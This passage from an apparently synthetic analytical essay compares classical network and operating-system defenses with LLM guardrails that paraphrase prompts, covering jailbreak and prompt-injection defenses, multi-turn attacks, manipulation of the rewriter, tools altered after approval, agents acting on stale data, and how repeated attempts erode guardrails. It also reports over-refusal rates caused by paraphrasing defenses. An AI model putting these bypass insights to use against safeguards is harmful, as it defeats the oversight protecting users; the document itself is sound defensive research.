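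To solve this, norm relies on the receiver's record of its connections. When an unfamiliar packet arrives from outside, the normalizer removes the data and forwards the rest as a probe. The receiver acknowledges the probe only if the connection is real, and the sender later resends the missing data. But the probe doesn't recover everything the two computers agreed on when they connected, such as window scaling, which makes long-distance connections faster. A normalizer that doesn't save this information has to forbid window scaling on every connection or accept some ambiguity after a restart.

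An overloaded monitor fails open, meaning that traffic continues without inspection, because the monitor handles only copies. A normalizer can fail closed, meaning that it stops forwarding what it can't process, because the traffic has to pass through it. Failing closed keeps attacks out but lets an attacker cut off honest users by overloading the normalizer. Handley and colleagues therefore proposed that a normalizer short of memory should drop connections that make no progress and keep the others.

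Norm's speed made such attacks harder. On a PC costing less than $1,000, it processed 101,000 packets of ordinary traffic per second, not counting the time to receive and send them. With every TCP packet duplicated, it still processed about 60,000 per second.

### What honest users lose

Engineers could work out which programs depend on a low TTL, but nobody can list everything that depends on the exact wording of a prompt, so the harm from rewriting prompts has to be measured.

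Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, presented at USENIX Security 2024. They gave GPT-4 seven language tasks, with 100 examples of each, and scored it on both the original text and a paraphrase. The table shows the results without an attack. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the measure varies by task.

| Task | Original text | Paraphrased text |
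|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate sentences | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Correcting grammar | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Detecting spam | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Summarizing | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The average loss was 0.14, and about three quarters of it came from grammar correction and hate speech detection. Like traceroute, grammar correction depends on something that the rewriting removes. A paraphraser probably fixes most of the mistakes before the text reaches the target model. That may not be the whole explanation, though, because delimiters reduced the grammar correction score to zero without changing the words.

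The drop in summarization scores may be partly due to the metric, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary scores lower if the paraphraser has replaced those words with synonyms.

Paraphrasing weakened the attacks. GPT-4's average score on the task the attacker wanted it to perform fell from 0.75 to 0.21. Liu and colleagues still concluded that none of the preventive defenses they tested, including paraphrasing, was sufficient.

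This drawback persists with newer models. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 defenses on an agent whose final answers came from either Qwen3.5-4B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound alarming, and 200 harmful ones. The quality score is the average of a judge model's ratings of the relevance, quality and helpfulness of answers to the harmless prompts.

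| Measure | Qwen, no defense | Qwen, paraphrasing | Llama, no defense | Llama, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 2.4% | 18.8% | 8.0% | 33.2% |
| Quality score | 76.4% | 48.3% | 76.0% | 47.0% |
| Response time | 72 s | 131 s | 14 s | 41 s |
| Tokens used | 2,286 | 4,224 | 298 | 1,097 |
| Harmful prompts answered | 3.7% | 10.4% | 2.5% | 6.5% |

False refusals would probably be rarer on everyday requests, because XSTest is designed to provoke them. But refusals don't explain the whole loss of quality. If every refusal scored zero and the refused prompts were otherwise typical, the extra refusals would account for about 13 of the 28 points that Qwen lost and 21 of the 29 that Llama lost, and the rest would have to come from worse answers.

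More surprisingly, paraphrasing made both models more likely to answer the harmful prompts in the last row, which contained no jailbreak. The numbers are small, rising from about 7 answered prompts to 21 on Qwen and from 5 to 13 on Llama. This is consistent with the idea that a paraphrase can make a harmful request sound milder without hiding its meaning, though the study doesn't establish the reason.

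Paraphrasing worked very well against actual jailbreaks, cutting the average success rate of nine kinds of attack on Llama from 34% with no defense to 0.67% (3 of 450 attempts). Some of this protection may come from a general tendency to refuse, since paraphrasing also made Llama refuse a third of the harmless XSTest prompts.

SmoothLLM caused fewer false refusals (10% on both models), but it raised Qwen's response time to 825 seconds, more than 11 times the time without a defense. On Llama, it lowered the average success rate of the nine attacks only to 20%.

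In a narrower test, paraphrasing did not lower quality. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes 10,000 email summaries that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote from 1,000 harmless spam emails, using ten different prompts. An automatic rater scored them 0.287 on average without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. A summary can tolerate rewording that would ruin a grammar exercise. The report still predicts that paraphrasing will lower quality on complicated or detailed prompts, which its data may not have included.

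Paraphrasing adds a delay that is hard to avoid because the target model can't start until the paraphraser has finished. A classifier can check a prompt while the target model is answering, and the system can discard the answer if the classifier finds an attack. A traffic normalizer must also process data before passing it on, but its work takes microseconds.

Professional documents are also difficult to paraphrase safely. *PARSE* (2026), which presents a defense for agents that work with such documents, calls paraphrasing indiscriminate because it rewrites legitimate authoritative language along with injected instructions. For example, if a lease says that a tenant "must" give notice in writing, a paraphrase that removes the commanding tone could change the obligation. Telling the rewriter to preserve code, file paths and numbers, as Nguyen and colleagues did, wouldn't protect the word "must".

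Rewriting less is one way to reduce the damage. If none of its variants looks riskier than the original request, *SRD-GUARD* sends the original with a warning attached. *SRD-GUARD* reports only a small increase in false refusals. But whenever the scoring fails to detect a risk, the target model receives the attacker's wording.

### Requests spread over several messages

Conversations can hide an attack much as fragments can. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages that each seem harmless, so the malicious intent "resides in no single message" (*SpecGuard*, 2026). A rewriter that handles each message separately could paraphrase them all faithfully and still pass on the whole attack.

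Tests of detectors suggest that memory helps. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector that converts each message into a list of numbers and uses it to update a running record of the conversation:

hₜ = RNN(hₜ₋₁, eₜ).

Here eₜ is the new message, hₜ₋₁ is the record so far, and RNN is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. A classifier then judges the conversation from the updated record and the new message.

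The test used 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext had an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian, another openly available guardrail, each scored 0.67. The gap probably overstates what memory alone contributes, because Albrethsen and colleagues had also trained their system on many multi-turn attacks, including other samples from some of the collections in the test.

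In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to review the whole conversation before each answer and weigh a harmless interpretation of the user's intent against a harmful one. The attack success rate averaged 14.5% across seven sets of multi-turn attacks, compared with 31.4% with the best competing defense and 74.9% with no defense. Here too, the training and the memory both contribute.

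A guardrail can take earlier turns into account by rereading the transcript every time, but this requires much more computation. For the longest conversation among the DeepContext jailbreaks, which had 49 turns, it would mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 49 = 1,225 turns instead of 49, and a language model's computation also grows faster than the length of the text. Reading only the last few messages requires less computation, but Albrethsen and colleagues note that an attack can span more messages than that.

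Designers of normalizers also had to choose between storing everything and missing something. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) describes defenses that compromise by keeping a compact representation of the conversation or adding up evidence of risk as it goes on.

A rewriter also needs memory of the conversation to serve honest users. "Make the second one shorter" is clear in a conversation, but a rewriter that receives only those words can't spell out what "the second one" is. *TwinGate* (2026) cites benchmark results in which defenses without memory missed harmful intent spread over several messages and wrongly flagged legitimate requests that took several steps.

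None of these systems rewrites the user's messages. *D-Judge* (2026) uses rewriting against multi-turn attacks, but it rewords the target model's answers. The rewriter is trained to change how judge models respond to them, which can mislead an automated attacker that uses a judge to plan its next message. With its rewriting, the average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, fell from 8.99 to 8.34. No one has tested whether a prompt rewriter with memory stops more multi-turn attacks than one without.

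### The rewriter as a target

A traffic normalizer has to withstand floods of packets and bugs in its own code, but it doesn't follow instructions written in the data. A language model used as a rewriter might, because it has to read the hostile text it is supposed to clean. Even without an attack, the paraphraser that Jain and colleagues used sometimes answered prompts instead of rewording them.

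Google's report on Gemini describes this danger for a classifier that looked for injections in retrieved emails, since an email could contain text designed to manipulate the classifier itself. Another classifier, which never received the email, checked whether the target model's proposed action was plausible given the user's request. It was the strongest defense in the tests. An attacker could still manipulate it through text in the proposed action, but would first have to get the target model to write that text.

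A rewriter can't get the same protection, because it can't clean text it never receives. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports an attack that got through its own sanitizer, which used GPT-4o to remove instruction-like content from the output of an agent's tools. A single success doesn't show how often such attacks work. It also doesn't show whether the text manipulated the sanitizer or merely looked like ordinary data.

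Changing an attack to get past a guardrail may weaken it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reworded 1,440 jailbreak prompts to look less like the known attacks that the guardrail's first stage searches for. This got 16.1% of the prompts past that stage, but only 1.4% went on to produce a jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts. However, the rewording targeted a similarity search, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks that give instructions to a rewriter.

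Developers can save money by using a rewriter that is weaker than the target model. *PISanitizer* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1-8B cleaning text for GPT-5. A weaker model can be a worse cleaner, as GPT-3.5-Turbo was in the PromptArmor tests. The attacks in those tests were not aimed at the cleaner, so the difference reflects its general ability, not its resistance to manipulation.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a paraphraser refuses to reword a prompt. If the system passes on the refusal in place of the prompt, it fails closed. Google's report warns that this can cause problems if the paraphraser is stricter than the target model, since honest users may lose answers they would otherwise have received. If the system sends the original prompt instead, it fails open for the prompts most likely to be harmful.

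Overload is also a concern because language models are much slower than norm. In tests by Mia and colleagues, paraphrasing added an average of 28 seconds to each response on Llama and 59 on Qwen. Whether an attacker could exploit this delay to shut out other users is untested.

### Verdicts on the three problems

The warning about legitimate uses also applies to guardrails that rewrite prompts, where the damage is harder to contain. A network administrator can switch off the one normalization that breaks traceroute, but a paraphraser's changes can't be switched off individually. The harm also depends on what each user needs from the text. Developers should measure it on their own users' tasks, since a good result on email summaries doesn't predict the result on tasks involving grammar or contracts.

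Memory is a real problem for guardrails that inspect conversations, and there is good reason to infer that it is also a problem for guardrails that rewrite prompts. The evidence, however, comes from systems that detect or refuse. It also doesn't show whether a rewriter needs its own memory or could rely on a separate detector that has one.

The lesson about attacks on the normalizer is a weaker guide to guardrails that rewrite prompts. It was about attacks that exhaust memory and processors, while the main worry about a language-model rewriter is that it could follow instructions in hostile text. Defense papers describe that risk, and at least one sanitizer has let an attack through, but these sources don't measure how often an attacker can take control of a rewriter.

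## Can the content change between the check and its use?

Traffic normalizers store data so that a sender can't swap in a different version later. Many programs take no such precaution and assume that what they checked will stay the same until they use it. An attacker who can change it in between gets past a check that worked correctly.

### A file replaced after a permission check

The standard example comes from Unix, where some programs run with an administrator's rights on behalf of ordinary users. Before such a program writes to a file that a user has named, it should confirm that the user could write there without its help. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, explain how this goes wrong. Suppose Ana asks the program to write to "notes", a file in a folder she can change:

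1. The program asks the operating system whether Ana may write to "notes", and the answer is yes.
2. Ana deletes the file and gives its name to a link that leads to the system's password file.
3. The program opens "notes" and writes to the password file, which Ana could not have changed herself.

Several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, had this flaw.

An attack is possible only if the program relies on an earlier check when it acts and the attacker can change what the program checked. If Ana had no rights over the folder, the gap between the check and the use would still exist, but she couldn't exploit it. Every folder along a path matters, because replacing any of them changes where the path leads.

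The operating system looks up a path name each time a program uses it, so the same name can lead to two different files. A program can avoid this by opening the file first, then checking and writing through the file descriptor it receives, a reference that stays attached to that file even if someone reuses the name. But the file's contents can still change, so a descriptor doesn't protect a program that checks the contents and later reads them again.

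Programmers have many chances to make this mistake. Wei and Pu's *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* lists 224 pairs of file operations that may allow such an attack and reports new cases in widely used programs, including the text editors vi and emacs.

### Wrappers that check one copy while the system uses another

A program opens files and network connections by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system. Some security tools put a wrapper around these calls that reads a call's arguments, such as a file path, and then allows the call, blocks it, or rewrites the arguments before the kernel (the core of the operating system) carries out the call. The wrapper is therefore a close classical analogue of a guardrail that rewrites prompts.

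*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed why many wrappers failed. A system call passes short arguments, such as a process number, directly, so the wrapper and the kernel use the same values. Longer arguments, such as a file path, stay in the program's memory, and the call passes only their address. The wrapper copies the path from that address and checks it, and the kernel then makes its own copy from the same address. Between the two copies, another thread (a part of the program that runs at the same time) can change the path.

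Content can still change after it has been rewritten. A wrapper may replace a dangerous argument with a safe one, but if it stores the safe value in memory that the program can still change, another thread can overwrite it before the kernel reads it. Watson called this variant "time of replacement to time of use". Of the 23 wrappers supplied with one toolkit, 16 had at least one flaw of these kinds.

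In that toolkit, the gaps between check and use often lasted only 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 millionths of a second on Watson's computer. Attacks still succeeded every time because the attacking program ran on the same machine and could detect the right moment.

The classical repair is to copy the data once, check the copy, and use that same copy. If x(t) is the content at time t, a vulnerable program runs

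Check(x(t₁)), then Use(x(t₂)),

while a repaired one sets c = x(t₁) and runs

Check(c), then Use(c).

An operating system can do this by bundling all of a call's arguments into one message, which both the wrapper and the kernel read. However, Watson notes that copying keeps the values the same, but what they refer to can still change. A copied path can lead to a different file by the time the kernel opens it, as "notes" did. Preventing that requires a check inside the kernel, which can lock the object until it has finished using it.

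### Fixed text and references in a prompt

A rewriting guardrail applies the classical repair without extra work if it sends the target model the exact string it rewrote and checked. The user can't access the guardrail's memory or alter the string on its way to the model. A second message is a new input and gets its own rewrite.

The same is true of a web page if an application pastes its text into the prompt. The page may change afterward, but the model reads the copy that the guardrail processed. That copy may be out of date, which is a different problem.

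The gap returns when an agent can follow a reference in the prompt, such as a web address, a file name or the name of a tool. The content behind the reference can change even if the prompt's text does not. An agent may fetch a page again, reread a file that someone has edited, or rely on a tool whose provider has replaced the description the user approved. Unless the guardrail also processes the new content, the agent reads text that nothing has checked or cleaned.

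Running the guardrail on everything the agent reads would close this gap for reading but not for actions. When an agent deletes a file or buys a ticket, the action applies to the current file or price, even if the agent's copy differs.

### A benchmark of 66 agent tasks

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) made the first dedicated study of check-to-use gaps in language-model agents. They started from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for PromptArmor. They kept 66 after removing the prompt-injection tasks and any task with fewer than two tool calls, since a gap needs both a check and a later use.

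They then went through the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand. They labeled a task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as an inbox or a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged. This broad standard covered 56 of the 66 tasks. Finding a free hour in a calendar and then booking it would count as vulnerable, because someone else could take the hour first. The benchmark therefore counts opportunities for something to go wrong, not successful attacks.

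Lilienthal and Hong tested three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model. One was prompt rewriting, in which a language model receives the user's request and a list of the agent's tools, then rewords the request so that the agent won't rely on old information. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. This is a rewriting guardrail, although it is meant to improve the agent's plan rather than to disable an attack in the wording.

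Rewording the requests had little effect. The number of tasks with a vulnerable plan fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suspect that the tasks were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools. Another likely reason is that rewording can't supply a tool that checks and acts in one step, so an agent without one still has to make one call to check and another to act.

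The second countermeasure was **monitoring**. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions in advance and labeled each ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check and use. A simple program then searched the agent's calls for those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's correct solutions, but only 14% of those the agent planned itself. The monitor checked only which tools the agent called, while the people who labeled the tasks also considered what the user wanted.

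The monitor seems to have raised almost no false alarms. For a detector that answers only yes or no, the standard summary score (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) equals

(1 + D − F)/2,

where D is the share of vulnerable sequences detected and F the share of safe ones wrongly flagged. The reported scores of 0.62 and 0.57 put F at about 1% and 0%. But only ten of the benchmark's tasks were safe, so this is weak evidence.

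The third was **tool fusing**, which replaces a risky pair of calls with a single tool that does both. In the messaging environment, it cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer ran between them. Fusing helps only if it joins the right pair. In one published example, the agent read several channels to find where a colleague had asked about a mug. The fused tool then listed the channels again and posted the reply, but the agent had chosen the channel from messages it read before the fused step.

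With all three in place, the share of complete agent runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from roughly eight tasks to five. The time between risky calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

The 12% is puzzling, because people labeled GPT-4o's plans vulnerable on 55 of the 66 tasks, or 83%. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. The combined test may have counted only the vulnerabilities that the monitor detected. The monitor caught 14% of the vulnerabilities in the agent's own sequences, and 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, which is 12% of 66. If that is right, both figures left out most vulnerable sequences, and the improvement is less informative than it looks.

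### Ten browser agents

Web pages change constantly, and an agent may take several seconds to decide what to do after looking at one. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. The cases covered changes in page layout, changes in data such as prices, and steps that expire, such as entering a one-time password.

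All ten agents failed every case that involved changing data or an expiring step. Seven also failed every layout case, while the other three passed them all. That makes 125 failures in 140 combinations of agent and case.

The three that coped with layout changes act on a page element, while the other seven click on a screen position, much like the difference between a file descriptor and a path name. A reference to a button stays attached to that button even if a different one takes its place on the screen. Neither method protects an agent when the button stays the same but the price next to it changes.

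The failure rate shows that these agents don't recheck a page before acting, but not how often this causes harm in ordinary browsing, because the researchers timed the artificial pages to change while the agent was planning. Two of the five real-site cases also asked for a live stock or Bitcoin price, and the agent failed if the price moved before it answered, which could happen to a person reading out the price too.

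Jiang and colleagues then tried two defenses on one of the agents. Adding a warning to its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The other defense recorded changes to the page while the agent was planning and canceled the action if there were any. Each of the 14 cases ran ten times, and a case counted as a failure if any run failed. The second defense cut the failure rate from 100% to zero and added less than 0.05 seconds per action.

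About 0.13 seconds still passed between the final check and the action. If planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds, one change to the page falls inside the gap with a probability of at most

w/(b − a).

For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, the changes fell in the gap only 0.2% and 0.3% of the time.

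The study doesn't report how many tasks the protected agent completed, and some of the agent's safety may come from not acting at all. For example, on a page whose price updates every few seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds would almost always find a change and cancel.

### Desktops and databases

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its action over ten desktop tasks. Rechecking the screen and the list of open windows just before the action caught the change in all 180 trials of two kinds of attack, with no false alarms. But it caught almost none of the web page changes that left the page looking the same. The attacker in these tests could already run programs in the agent's desktop session, which is far more access than a website has, but the result still shows that a second check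 can catch only changes in what it compares.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied agents that write to a database, for example to delete a file or grant someone access, while others are changing it. In the main test, the researchers made each change happen just before the agent's write. Some changes made the agent's action unsafe and others were harmless.

| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
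|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if the record's version number is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the stated safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no check at all. It let through every harmful change, and these made up 45.5% of the trials by design. In the last two methods, the database checks and writes in a single operation, so there is no gap in which the content can change.

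When changes arrived at random times instead, the separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. In one busy setting, agents that wrote without checking made unsafe writes in 66% of attempts. A check just before the action therefore protects well against accidents but not against someone who can control the timing. The browser defense also relies on attackers being unable to predict when the agent will act.

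Checking the safety conditions worked well only for conditions that someone had written down. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete, the check missed all five.

The version check also depended on where the version number came from. No unsafe writes occurred when the surrounding software recorded the version that the agent had read, but 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the language model supplied the number, because models sometimes wrote a version they hadn't seen. One small model did so in 43.7% of its proposals.

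### Tools that change after approval

The longest gaps between check and use involve tools. Many applications connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server supplies each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The user approves the tool, and the model reads the description whenever it decides what to call. *ETDI* (2025) uses the term "rug pull" for a provider maliciously altering a tool after the user has approved it, and notes that standard clients typically don't recheck the definition on each call.

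Tools change often, mostly for innocent reasons. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. Between versions, 51.1% changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses, and 4.2% moved to a different host under the same name. A move may only mean a new hosting company, and the figures don't show how many changes were malicious. The figures also exclude changes to tool definitions, which the registry doesn't record.

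*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined the definitions directly, in 604 releases of 39 servers. It found 580 changes to a tool's inputs that left every old call valid, so ordinary software would accept the update without flagging it. At least 76 of these gave the agent a new or wider choice over something important, such as where data goes. One update, for example, let the agent choose which command interpreter would run its commands, so a user's earlier limits on commands might no longer have the same effect. The problem was concentrated in a few servers. In a survey of eight MCP clients and scanners, none was known to ask for approval again after such a change, though the researchers couldn't determine the behavior of two.

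A guardrail that cleans tool descriptions could apply the classical fix by storing the cleaned text and giving the model that copy every time. It would then have to clean any new version of a description before the model saw it. No one has tested a rewriting guardrail on descriptions that change.

Even a perfect copy of a tool's description wouldn't reveal a change in what the tool does. In the tests by Ameur and colleagues, a tool that behaved differently but kept an identical definition got past every rule tested. *ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools whose responses drifted over several weeks while every recorded server version stayed the same. Some drift is harmless, since one of the tools reports current conditions, but an unchanged version number can't guarantee that a tool still behaves as it did at approval.

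### Different answers for prompts and agents

If a guardrail rewrites a single prompt and sends the resulting string directly to the target model, an attacker has no chance to change it in between, so the old warning about content changing after a check doesn't predict a weakness here. Developers can lose this protection only by processing the text again after the check, which is a mistake in the order of steps.

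The warning predicts a real and widespread weakness in agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, traces stale files, changed web pages and altered tools to one cause: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Strong evidence shows that agents act on outdated information, but it comes from tests of agents, not of the guardrails that rewrite agents' input. No one has tested how often such a guardrail would miss content that changed after cleaning.

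Rewriting the user's request is also a poor remedy. It removed two vulnerable plans out of 55, and a written warning had no measurable effect on the browser agent. The defenses that worked were in the software that carries out the action, where a check can run at the moment of use.

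## Do random rewording and repeated attempts change the picture?

The classical bypasses work every time or never, except for races, which depend on timing. IIS decoded a given address the same way for every visitor, so an address that got past its check kept working until Microsoft changed the code. A paraphraser that samples its words at random can turn the same prompt into different text each time, so an attacker may get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Each attempt therefore succeeds with some probability, and an attacker who fails can try again.

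### How small chances add up

If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the guardrail, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A guardrail that stops 95% of attacks in a fixed test would therefore stop only about 60% of attackers who each try ten times, and fewer than 1% of those who each try 100 times.

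Repetition is especially useful for jailbreaks, because a user who wants harmful information needs only one good answer. In prompt injection, the victim's agent may read the attacker's text only once, but an attacker with access to the same system can test versions of the text on it first. For example, in the tests reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, attack programs revised a text over many queries, and the researchers then tried the best version on 500 conversations the programs had not seen. It cost less than $10 to produce a text that was highly successful against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

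Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose half of an attacker's requests never succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but with ten attempts at each request, only 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 33%, of requests succeed at least once. If 5% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, further attempts would gain nothing.

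Both sides can also learn. An attacker who reads a refusal and revises the prompt may have a better chance next time. The rewriter that Kaneko and colleagues keep training during use has the opposite effect . If pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A fixed test estimates only p₁, and only roughly, since a real attacker would probably start with a different prompt.

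### The case for randomness

An attacker can't predict the exact text that a random paraphraser will pass to the model. This matters most for attacks tuned to an exact string, such as GCG suffixes. Randomness can also slow the search for a working prompt, because a failure may mean that the prompt was poor or only that the paraphrase was unlucky, and the attacker has to repeat the attempt to find out which. Even *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that random defenses better resist attackers who can only send queries and see the results.

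The other argument for randomness is that a vote over several random versions of a prompt can have a mathematical guarantee. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks that add a suffix, and it depends on the assumption that the suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change.

The defense's success depends heavily on k. In the Llama 2 tests by Robey and colleagues, the average attack prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing a tenth of the prompt replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. For k = 8, their formula implies that a single altered copy defeats the attack about 78% of the time and that a vote over ten copies has a harmless outcome 99% of the time. For k = 12, a single copy defeats the attack only about 9% of the time, and the vote has a harmless outcome less than 0.1% of the time.

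The evidence that k is small comes from suffixes that GCG found by attacking undefended models. That search did not favor suffixes that tolerate changed characters, so the same k may not hold for an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM. The guarantee also covers only a single submission. If an attacker sends the k = 8 prompt 100 times and SmoothLLM makes new random changes to the copies each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer is nearly two thirds. The guarantee does not apply to attacks such as PAIR, which have no suffix.

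*Towards Realistic Guarantees* relaxes the assumption by allowing a small share ε of the heavily altered suffixes to keep working. This fits real suffixes better, but it still requires estimates of k and ε. The new guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't see SmoothLLM's random choices or adapt the suffix during a single call. An attacker could still try a different suffix after the call ends.

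Robey and colleagues tested attacks designed with SmoothLLM in mind and found them no stronger than attacks designed for an undefended model. But the search for these attacks needed gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide, so the researchers had to attack an approximation of it. The history of image recognition is a reason to be cautious about such results.

### Defenses that transformed images

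An image classifier can make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice. An attack usually creates one by computing a gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then adjusting the pixels step by step. Several defenses transformed the image before classifying it to try to remove the attacker's changes.

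Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven had looked strong largely because they left attackers with missing, wrong or random gradients, which hindered existing attacks. New attacks that accounted for this defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

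One of the six offered a choice of five transformations, including cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% under attack. The designers thought it crucial that attackers couldn't know the random choices made for each image.

An attack can't usefully compute a gradient through JPEG compression. But a compressed picture looks almost the same as the original, so if g is the transformation, g(x) ≈ x. The new attack therefore ran each image through g as usual but ignored g when it computed the gradient of the classifier f:

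∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The attack handled random transformations by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image, and accuracy fell to 0%. A transformation has to preserve the picture to be useful, which also made it easy to work around.

Another defense resized each image at random and added a random border. The strongest attack its designers tried left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues cut this to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials. Their attack didn't depend on chance, because averaging over the random choices produced images that worked for nearly all of those choices.

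PixelDefend was closer to normalization because it replaced each image with a similar one to which a generative model assigned a higher probability. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy under attack, and the new attack reduced that to 9%. The researchers also found adversarial examples that even a perfect version of Defense-GAN, a related defense, would leave unchanged, much as a normalizer leaves a forbidden path unchanged if it is already in canonical form. The real Defense-GAN was imperfect and altered such images, and the best attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

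These techniques don't transfer directly to text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. The lesson about testing still applies. An attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the defense disrupts that particular attack, and testers can only find out which by designing an attack around the defense. By 2020, researchers were publishing detailed guidance on how to design such attacks.

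### When a fixed version is safer

Lucas and colleagues studied attackers who repeatedly submit the same image. They called this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which shrinks as N grows. A classifier that makes the same random choices every time gives the same answer however often the attacker submits the image.

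To measure this, the researchers used randomized smoothing, the image technique that inspired SmoothLLM. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. The fixed version used the same noise for every prediction. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with 100 copies per vote.

Against attackers who used gradients, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once the vote included five or more copies, so the protection came from averaging rather than unpredictability. Another defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Under attack, it was 88% accurate with random noise and 67% accurate with one fixed noise pattern. Rotating among three fixed patterns did as well as random noise, so in this case some variety helped, but it didn't have to be random.

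The equivalent change for a paraphrasing guardrail would be to fix the random seed so that a given prompt always produces the same paraphrase. An attacker would then gain nothing by repeating a prompt word for word, unless the target model samples its answers at random. A fixed seed wouldn't stop an attacker who changes the prompt each time. Lucas and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the benefit for paraphrasers is untested.

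### Ten attempts at 300 harmful requests

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measures how repeated attempts affect language-model defenses. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tested on 300 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. In the fixed test, each defense faced one ready-made prompt per behavior. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote its own prompts, had up to ten attempts at each behavior, and could see the replies to its earlier attempts. The same classifier judged success in both tests.

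The self-reminder in the table adds a note about the model's safety obligations after the user's message. Spotlighting here marks the whole user message as data. The layered defense combines the two and has the target model review its own answer before releasing it. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Defense | Qwen, fixed test | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed test | Llama, ten attempts |
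|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Paraphrasing | 31.3 | not tested | 13.7 | not tested |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered defense | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

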